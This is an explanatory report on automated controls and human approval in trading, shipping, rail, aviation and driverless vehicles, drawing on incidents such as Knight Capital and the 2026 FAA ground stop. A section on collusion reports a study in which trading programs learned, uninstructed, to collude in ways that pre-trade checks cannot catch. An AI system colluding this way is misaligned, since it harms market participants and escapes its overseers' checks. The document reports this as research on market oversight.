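The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their checks must run automatically before the trade, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The checks must block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The rule's text, in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), also puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer cannot raise its own limit.

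The rule lets the broker set the limits. *Market Access Rule*, a summary of inspection findings from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, lists firms with unreasonable capital limits and firms that let an exchange set their limits without taking part in the decision. Those firms had standing approval on paper, but the responsible people had not properly considered what they were approving.

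EU standards in force since 2018 specify when a person must step in. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. If a firm wants to send an order that its checks have blocked, the risk management staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. Firms must also have a "kill switch" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange. It cannot undo completed trades, and somebody usually has to decide to use it.

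Exchanges add limits that apply to everyone. In the United States, the price band for a large company's shares normally runs from 5% below to 5% above the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A market-wide halt depends on how far the S&P 500 index of large companies has fallen since the previous day's close.

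| Control | What happens automatically | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's pre-trade checks | Rejects an order outside the limits | Changing a limit; in the EU, authorising an exception |
| EU limit on repeated execution | Disables the algorithm | Turning it back on |
| Stop function | Cancels unexecuted orders once triggered | Usually the decision to trigger it, and the restart |
| US price bands | Block trades outside the band, then pause the share | Some discretionary pauses |
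| US market-wide halt | Stops trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% or 13%, if before 3:25 p.m., and for the day after 20% | Nothing at the time, since regulators approved the thresholds beforehand |

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. That September, a joint SEC and CFTC report traced much of the fall to one large sale of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500. A fund had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

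The times below are in New York time and come from the joint report, the exchange operator CME's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, and CME Group's own account.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
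| 2:45:28 | After a 12.75-point drop in about half a second, CME's system pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:47:54 | A share in the consulting company Accenture trades for one cent |
| About 2:51 | The fund's algorithm finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The limit on volume made the problem worse. The algorithm aimed to sell about 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from 50,000 contracts to 100,000, its target would rise from about 4,500 to 9,000. High-frequency firms were raising volume by rapidly passing contracts back and forth, without adding many lasting buyers. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same fund had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and with attention to price.

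The fund had 13 minutes to cancel before CME's automatic pause, which is long enough for a trader to act. But the algorithm was working as configured, so no malfunction would have prompted anyone to stop it. The better time to intervene was before 2:32, when somebody could have added a minimum price.

CME's pause took effect without anyone's approval and helped the E-mini, but individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, and orders went to other exchanges. Many trading firms' programs had also paused automatically, leaving staff to decide whether to resume. Some stayed out of the market, which was prudent for each firm but removed buyers when sellers most needed them. Some orders then matched with placeholder offers at absurd prices. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash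 Probe Report*. In this case, people made their most direct decisions about individual trades after the trades had happened.

The cause remains disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the joint report had not mentioned, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them.

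Regulators changed the automatic limits. The market-wide halt had required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have stopped trading. Within weeks, exchanges began pausing trading in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% in five minutes. In 2013 they started replacing those pauses with price bands and introduced the current market-wide thresholds. They also banned the placeholder offers and set clearer rules for cancelling trades.

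### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was running old software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician installing an update missed one of eight servers, which still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That server kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled.

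Staff had several chances to prevent the loss or limit it:

| When | What people could have done | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest the old program after changing how it counted completed shares | Nobody retested it |
| From 27 July 2012 | Have a second technician check the update | Knight had no written procedure requiring this |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Act on 97 automatic e-mails about an error | Staff did not normally review such messages, and nobody acted |
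| From 9:30 a.m. | Disconnect the system from the market | Staff searched for the fault while orders continued |
| During the 45-minute incident | Restore all eight servers to a safe version | Staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault |

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stocks that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

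Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions built up, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. At an even rate, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have taken effect within the first second. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff supervised the system and could veto its trading, but they lacked the information to do so quickly and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

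The market access rule was already in force. Knight's chief executive had signed its annual certificate in March 2012, but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The SEC found that a simple second check of the update could have prevented the incident. In 2014 it adopted stronger testing requirements for exchanges and other central systems, but these do not cover ordinary brokers. In 2023 it proposed extending them to large brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

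### Later tests of the limits

When shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, the new price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Some funds reopened at a price that immediately caused another pause. The bands prevented trades at one cent, but the repeated pauses made it harder to work out what the funds were worth. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading.

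Market-wide halts stopped US share trading on four days in March 2020. Each lasted 15 minutes, and trading resumed as planned. A halt gives people time to reconsider their orders, but they may still not want to buy. On 16 March, the S&P 500 finished 12% down despite the halt.

Pausing one market can also disturb another. The pound suddenly fell by about 9% against the dollar in October 2016, and the Bank of England found that pauses in currency futures trading at CME may have amplified the fall, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. Some firms used futures prices to set their own, so the pauses removed information they relied on. Pre-trade checks also still miss errors. In 2022, a Citigroup trader's mistaken order led to the sale of $1.4 billion of European shares.

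The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithms have generally improved trading in normal conditions, but that some kinds may worsen periods of stress. The record of the limits is consistent with this, since they catch a wildly mispriced order more reliably than a large number of reasonable orders that are all buys or all sells.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

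A program can also learn a strategy that no one at the firm chose. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several programs received private information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how heavily to trade on it. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. Competing programs would normally trade heavily, which moves the price and reduces everyone's profit. The simulated programs often learned to trade less and earned more than they would have by competing.

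The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could detect from the price that another had traded too heavily. It then traded more heavily itself, which reduced both programs' profits, so holding back became more profitable. When random trading was common, a program that traded heavily sometimes made an unlucky loss and stopped before learning that heavy trading was profitable on average. Because the programs all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

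Pre-trade checks would not detect either kind of collusion, since each order has an ordinary size and price. Competition law is also awkward to apply because it usually requires an agreement or communication between firms. The experiment does not show that collusion happens in real markets, where there are more competitors and conditions change before a program can practise the same situation many thousands of times. In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, nevertheless included collusion among the risks of AI trading agents (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

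### Similar models acting alike

Central banks worry more about AI systems that react to the same news in the same way. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people did and varied less in their strategies. The models did not reproduce the large price bubbles that human traders create. In other experiments, language models followed the crowd less than people do, though instructions to maximise profit could make them follow it more.

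These results are reassuring about the risk of traders copying one another, but less so about the risk of traders using similar methods. Traders who use the same model will still sell together if it produces the same result for each of them. As with the data centres in Virginia, each firm may have sensibly approved its own limits without knowing how many others would react in the same way.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries, warned in October 2025 that heavy reliance on the same models could cause herd-like behaviour, according to Sharecafe's *Global Regulators Increase Scrutiny of AI Risks*. It also found that regulators were at an early stage in monitoring AI, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 sound practices for AI, which cover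 firms' governance and how they develop and use their systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). Even if every firm followed such practices, their models could still all sell at once.

The European Central Bank concluded in November 2026 that firms relying on a few AI providers can share risks even when they use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). That month Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, drew attention to traders using a small group of models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports.

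Evidence from real markets is scarce, so central banks are running simulations. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, has language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. Researchers plan to compare the models with simpler rule-based programs, find out what makes the models act alike and test ways to reduce that similarity.

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that financial firms used advanced AI for core trading and investment decisions. One main reason was that firms considered such systems too hard to interpret and predict for the benefits to justify the risk. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders also cited the danger of agents going rogue and the value of human relationships.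 Seers (2026) cites a survey finding that 52% of finance firms already use AI agents, but trading firms mostly give them lower-risk work such as research.

This is a good argument against treating AI agents as a present cause of market crashes. It is a weaker guide to next year, because firms are holding back mainly on their own judgement of costs and benefits. The Financial Policy Committee expects that judgement to change as the technology improves, and thinks adoption could then accelerate significantly. Older kinds of machine learning are already in use, and Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* that the Bank warned AI was moving into trading functions that directly affect markets.

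Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considers it unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an AI agent takes. In the June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide limits or kill switches for faulty AI models. Existing trading halts depend only on prices, so they would respond to a crash caused by AI. A more selective stop would have to identify the orders that came from the faulty model. EU firms record which person or algorithm made each trading decision, but two firms' algorithms can rely on the same model even if the records list them under different names.

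## Where do people still approve the movement of goods and vehicles?

Software directs the movement of most goods under approval given in advance, while people still approve most movements of the ships, trains, aircraft and trucks that carry them. A retailer's computer can order a product, and a customs system can let it into the country, without anyone considering that particular product. But the truck that delivers it usually has a driver, and an airliner needs a controller's clearance to take off. Driverless trains and taxis are the main exceptions.

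The table follows a container of saucepans from a foreign factory to a shop. Practices vary between companies and countries.

| Step | What software does | What a person approves | Main kind of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Places an order when stock falls to a set level | New suppliers, very large orders | Standing approval |
| Booking | Accepts cargo within the space a customer has contracted | The contract, dangerous goods | Standing approval |
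| Customs | Gives each shipment a risk score | Release or examination of flagged shipments | Standing approval below the threshold, prior approval above it |
| Loading plan | Proposes a position for each container | The plan, including the ship's stability | Prior approval |
| Terminal | Assigns cranes, vehicles and storage places | Restarts after a fault, entry to automated areas | Standing approval |
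| Warehouse | Allocates stock to orders and tells staff what to collect | Shortages, damaged goods | Standing approval |
| Road delivery | Plans the route and delivery times | The driver decides each manoeuvre | A person drives, unless the truck is driverless |

### From an order to a ship

An automatic ordering program acts when stock falls to the reorder point:

reorder point = average daily sales × delivery time in days + safety stock

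Suppose a retailer sells an average of 40 saucepans a day and a new shipment takes 60 days to arrive, so it sells an average of 2,400 while it waits. If daily sales vary independently with a standard deviation of 15, a safety stock of about 190 will prevent a shortage in 95% of delivery periods. The program therefore orders more when stock, including saucepans already on their way, falls to about 2,590.

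If a planner raises the target from 95% to 99%, the safety stock increases to about 270 items. Across 500 similar products, that change adds almost 40,000 items, and nobody needs to approve each extra order. Payment for the goods may also be automatic.

Booking works similarly. Staff at the retailer and the shipping line negotiate a contract for space, often once a year, and software then accepts individual bookings within it. People deal with containers that miss their ship. They also review dangerous goods, because a wrongly packed chemical can set a ship on fire.

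Shipping lines must send cargo details for US-bound containers to US customs at least 24 hours before loading. A program scores each shipment using rules and intelligence about the goods, companies and route. Officers review shipments that score above a threshold, and can have a container scanned or opened, or tell the line not to load it. Most of the rest enter without an officer examining them. In 2007 Congress required every US-bound container to be scanned at the foreign port by 2012, but the government has repeatedly postponed the requirement.

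As with a bank's fraud score, the threshold determines how many shipments officers have to review. If the program flags more than they can check, the agency must hire more people, let containers pile up, or raise the threshold, which shortens the queue without making the goods any safer.

### Cranes and dockworkers

At a container terminal, planners prepare the loading plan with software, and a ship's officer checks that the vessel will be stable. Software then turns the plan into thousands of moves. It chooses a crane, a vehicle and a storage place for each container, and revises these choices when a truck arrives late. If this software fails, the cranes may still work, but nobody knows which container to lift, as happened at Maersk's terminals after the NotPetya attack of 2017.

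Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993. In the most automated terminals, driverless vehicles carry containers across the yard and cranes stack them without an operator. One person in a control room may supervise several cranes and take over when a container is crooked or a truck driver is nearby. Even where machines can move without prior approval, staff must shut off part of the yard before anyone walks into it, so technicians need approval to enter.

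Dockworkers at US ports from Maine to Texas have used their union contract to limit automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), agreed on the contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), after a three-day strike in October 2024. Union members ratified it in February 2025, and it runs until 30 September 2030. It keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, but they must agree on staffing and job protection with the union, and new partly automated cranes come with additional jobs for dockworkers.

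The ban requires a person to take part, but not to approve each move. Before the settlement, the union leader Dennis Daggett complained that some partly automated cranes already did about 95% of their work alone, with an operator stepping in only for the last six feet as a container came down onto a truck. Those six feet are especially important because the truck driver is underneath or close by. Even so, a terminal could satisfy the contract while software decided where almost every container went.

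Employers argue that American ports have little room to expand and that these cranes let them handle more containers on the same land. They also say that more cargo means more work for dockworkers. Automation can also keep people away from heavy machinery, and a fixed staffing requirement makes the investment harder to justify. However, the consulting firm McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but that their productivity had fallen by 7% to 15%. Limits on automation may therefore cost employers money without making ports slower. On the West Coast, where a different union's contract has allowed automation since 2008, some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach already use driverless vehicles.

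### When a food distributor lost its ordering system

Warehouse software decides which order gets the last pallet of yogurt, where a worker should collect it and which truck it goes on. A supervisor normally sees only the orders the software cannot fill.

United Natural Foods Inc. (UNFI), one of North America's largest grocery distributors, noticed intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut the whole network down the next evening, according to Claims Journal (2025). The shutdown stopped every business system, from ordering to shipping. One forklift operator, whom managers had sent home that Friday, said the managers could not call other staff to tell them to stay away. By Sunday some operators were back at work, preparing shipments with pen and paper.

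UNFI still had food, forklifts and drivers, but its staff no longer had an automatic record of which shop wanted what. The effect on shops depended largely on how much they bought from UNFI and whether they knew another supplier, as the examples in Grocery Dive illustrate:

| Shop | Reliance on UNFI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Darlings Grocery, Wisconsin | About two-thirds of its products | It received no confirmation of its order on 8 June; other wholesalers filled shelves, but with fewer organic products |
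| Charley Family Shop 'n Save, Pennsylvania | Needed a substitute for its usual deliveries | It found a wholesaler in North Carolina through industry contacts and stayed almost fully stocked |
| Orcas Food Co-op, Washington | A significant share, alongside dozens of local suppliers | It bought from other suppliers |
| LaBonne's Markets, Connecticut | Some natural and gluten-free products | It missed one order and ran out of some items |

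Darlings' co-owner also had to guess how much to buy from the substitute suppliers, because customers might not want those products once the usual ones returned. An ordering program would have had no relevant sales history either, so a person would probably have had to decide anyway. At a Whole Foods shop in Manhattan, a reporter found empty shelves where ice cream, white bread and yogurt were normally stocked.

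Deliveries returned gradually, although *Supply chains under (cyber) attack* (Rodríguez García and Ponce, 2025) describes a halt of almost ten days. UNFI (2025) announced on 13 June that the vast majority of its distribution centres were shipping and receiving again, with manual work where necessary. Medford Food Co-op's *UNFI Service Disrupted* (2025) records a small delivery on 11 June and a return to the regular schedule on 17 June. By 26 June, UNFI had restored electronic ordering and invoicing.

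UNFI estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). It put the cost of extra labour, spoiled food and inefficiency from manual work at $20 million.

An attack on one software supplier can also disrupt several companies at once. Rodríguez García and Ponce report that a 2024 attack on Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, forced most British warehouses of the supermarket chain Morrisons back to manual processes and affected Starbucks shops in the United States.

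### How transport modes differ

Who approves a vehicle's movements depends in large part on how easily it can stop. A train can usually wait on the track, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands.

| Vehicle | Who approves an ordinary movement | What automation may do alone | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | The officer on watch | Hold a course | The crew steers by hand |
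| Train with a driver | A signaller or timetable program sets the route; the driver moves the train | Apply the brakes | The train usually stops |
| Driverless metro train | Nobody, on a normal journey | Drive, stop and open the doors | The train stops and control-room staff intervene |
| Airliner | A controller gives the clearance; the pilot accepts it | Fly the cleared route | The pilots fly by hand |
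| Driverless taxi | Nobody, within the permitted area | Every ordinary manoeuvre | The car tries to stop safely |

Railways have a standard scale, the grades of automation:

| Grade | How the train runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver relies on sight and signals | Many trams |
| 1 | The driver controls the train, with automatic braking as protection | Many main-line trains |
| 2 | Software drives between stations; the driver starts the train and handles problems | London's Victoria line |
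| 3 | Software drives, with an attendant on board | London's Docklands Light Railway |
| 4 | The train needs no staff on board | Copenhagen Metro |

A grade 4 train still has people responsible for it. Control-room staff watch the line and decide, for example, how to deal with passengers on the track. The scale also covers freight trains. The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia, which its staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away.

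Automatic braking is a protective system that can overrule the driver. In its simplest form, the program calculates

stopping distance = speed × brake delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A train travelling at 40 metres a second (144 km/h), with a brake delay of 3 seconds and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, needs 120 + 1,000 = 1,120 metres to stop. If the program warns the driver ten seconds before the train must brake, the warning comes 1,520 metres before the stopping point. The driver keeps control by slowing down in time; otherwise the program brakes without the driver's approval.

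The result depends on correct information about the train. If its brakes could slow it by only 0.2 metres per second squared, the calculated braking distance would rise from 1,000 metres to 4,000. Staff who enter a train's braking data before departure therefore help set the limit at which the software intervenes. In 2008, the US Congress required automatic braking on many main lines, and railways finished installing it in 2020.

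### Why controllers give clearances and machines give collision warnings

Air traffic controllers approve takeoffs, landings, routes and heights in advance by issuing clearances. The pilot repeats each clearance back and can refuse it if the aircraft cannot comply safely. Software helps controllers predict conflicts, but they also have to weigh storms, fuel shortages, closed runways and pilots' requests. They usually have minutes to decide, which is enough time for a conversation. A machine that issued clearances would have to handle the same exceptions, and pilots would need a person to turn to when it could not.

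A possible collision leaves much less time. Controllers normally keep airliners at cruising height at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft flying towards each other at the same height, each at 450 knots, would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 20 seconds.

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals directly with nearby aircraft. It first warns the crew to look for traffic. If the danger grows, it instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Two equipped aircraft coordinate their instructions so that they do not both descend. Pilots must follow the instruction even if it contradicts a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller stops directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is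 over.

A collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 showed why this order of authority matters. A controller told a Russian airliner to descend just before its collision-avoidance system told it to climb. The crew followed the controller. The other aircraft's crew was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and 71 people died in the collision. International rules later made it clearer that the system's instruction takes priority over the controller's. A pilot usually still moves the controls, but regulators and airlines approved the choice of manoeuvre in advance. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre.

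### The router that grounded American flights

On 13 November 2026, a router installation at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, stopped departures across the United States. Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that technicians had failed to install the router on 21 October. When they tried again in November, a flaw in a fibre-optic line caused more trouble, but a technician "forced it through", according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

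The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, emphasises a different cause, two incompatible types of router, and says that moving a circuit from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Both accounts may be right, since a technician can force through an installation whose design is also faulty. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also blamed inadequate network monitoring, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*.

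The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. These attempts disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. The FAA halted departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. Airliners need a clearance to leave, so officials could stop them by withholding it. Officials could not stop the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air this way, but some radar and radio links still worked, and all the aircraft landed safely. Their collision-avoidance equipment does not rely on the ground network.

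Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. The US government saw no link to that month's outages at companies such as Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

As at Knight Capital, a technician's change to supporting equipment had far larger effects than any single decision operating staff normally approve. Engineers ended the outage by blocking the El Dorado site and another in Texas. The FAA then disabled a broadcast function on the routers involved and about 60 similar ones, so the equipment could do less without anyone's approval.

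### What remote staff can decide for driverless vehicles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Aurora, which launched driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, say that their remote staff advise vehicles but do not steer them. A car that reaches a blocked street can send video and a question to a remote worker, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around it. The car's software still decides whether the suggestion is safe to follow. Staff can also send a crew to move a stuck vehicle. Some other companies do have people steer remotely, such as Vay, whose remote drivers deliver rental cars in Las Vegas.

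Remote advice works best when the vehicle can wait. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a remote worker might need to understand the scene, so the software must handle sudden hazards alone. It must also detect when it needs help, which means remote staff offer little protection when a car enters a closed road without detecting the closure.

### California's freeway order

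Regulators approve driverless taxi services but not each trip. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits that specify where and under what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. In an August 2026 letter, Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the commission, wrote about Waymo's request for approval of a revised passenger safety plan and a new type of vehicle. Once both regulators have agreed, the cars can make any number of trips within those limits.

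On 11 November 2026 the DMV withdrew part of that standing approval by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers commercial service and driverless testing.

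The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. A DMV spokesman says in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Earlier in the year, Waymo had suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents at closed construction zones in Arizona and California, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The November incidents suggest that those measures did not fully solve the problem.

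Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else. It had allowed it in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Outside California, the company withdrew its own approval without waiting for a regulator. Its cars continued to use city streets.

Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November, also found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That is a good reason to keep the service on city streets, but it does not resolve the DMV's concern about road workers, because the overall crash rate can be low while one kind of error remains common. The cars also share software, so the same mistake can recur across the fleet, as it did when three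 cars entered the same closure.

The DMV's restriction will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. The department acted six days after the Burlingame incident, which is quick for a regulator but too slow to stop an individual car. Local emergency officials can act faster under a recent California law that lets them order a fleet to leave or avoid an area and gives the company two minutes to direct its cars to comply. Police can also cite the company for a driverless car's traffic violations under rules the state approved in April 2026 (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*).

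## When a person must approve, does the person really decide?

A person who must approve an action really decides only if they could notice a bad proposal and refuse it. Many approval steps don't meet this condition. In experiments and in several well-documented accidents, people let through errors they had the authority to stop, usually because they saw only the information the machine gave them or had too much else to look at. They do better when they have fewer cases to review and their own source of information.

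### What a real approval needs

Suppose a program asks a control-room operator to approve disconnecting a transmission line. To really decide, the operator needs time to work out what will happen to the neighbouring lines, and enough competence to tell a dangerous proposal from one that is only unusual. They also need information from outside the program, such as a separate meter or a call to the crew, because a check that uses the program's own figures will repeat any mistakes in them. They must have the authority to say no without asking a manager first. Refusing must also not harm them, because an operator who is reprimanded for every delay will soon stop refusing.

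Time is the easiest of these to measure. A reviewer who receives 40 requests an hour has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can check only 12 an hour and must either approve the other 28 without a proper check or let a queue build up.

Penalties are harder to spot, and managers can impose them without meaning to. Everyone can see the problems a refusal causes, such as a late maintenance job, but nobody can point to an accident it prevented.

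Thapa and colleagues warn that people with formal authority over infrastructure that uses AI may not have effective control of it under stress. They describe a hypothetical grid operator, short of time and tired of alerts, who accepts an unsafe recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. The operator is free to refuse but lacks the time and independent information to recognize that they should.

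### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to supervise the machine. The supervisor must also handle whatever the designers could not automate, including many emergencies. Most of the time, though, the supervisor only has to watch, and Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person cannot maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

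When a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more factors into account, the person approving its decisions cannot check them by repeating the work. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This is true of dispatchers who approve new output levels for hundreds of power plants every five minutes.

Automation bias further weakens such checks. Bengio and colleagues define it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or follow the machine's advice when it is wrong. This is partly reasonable, since checking takes effort and people have some reason to trust a machine that was right the last 99 times, but the approval step exists to catch the rare errors. Reliance can also reduce competence. In one clinical study that Bengio and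 colleagues cite, clinicians' detection rate without AI fell by about 6 percentage points after three months of working with it.

### How often people accept a machine's mistakes

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

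Professionals make the same kind of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays for signs of cancer after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggested grades were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
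|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Advice from language models can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's advice. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the advice, but this did not fully protect them from its errors.

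The effort of disagreeing matters too. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a mistake if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A company that lets staff approve with one click but requires a form to refuse should expect more approvals, whatever the quality of the proposals.

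None of these experiments took place in a control room, and comparable figures for infrastructure operators are hard to find. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for grid operators who receive advice from a neural network. The test measures how long operators take, how many changes they make to the grid and how far equipment remains outside its limits, and it uses a heart monitor to estimate their mental workload. It could be used to measure error rates, but the pilot had only one participant, too few to give a usable rate.

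### Three errors that passed approval at Citigroup

Dual control normally requires two people, but three handled the payment that Citigroup got wrong in August 2020. The bank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent about $900 million (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). To keep the loan's principal inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields in its loan software, but they filled in only one. The person who entered the payment, the person who checked it and the manager who approved it all believed that one was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't give the amount.

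No control at the bank caught the error before the money had gone, and staff discovered it the next day. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million and won in court in 2021. An appeal court reversed that decision in September 2022, partly because the loan was not due for another three years, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

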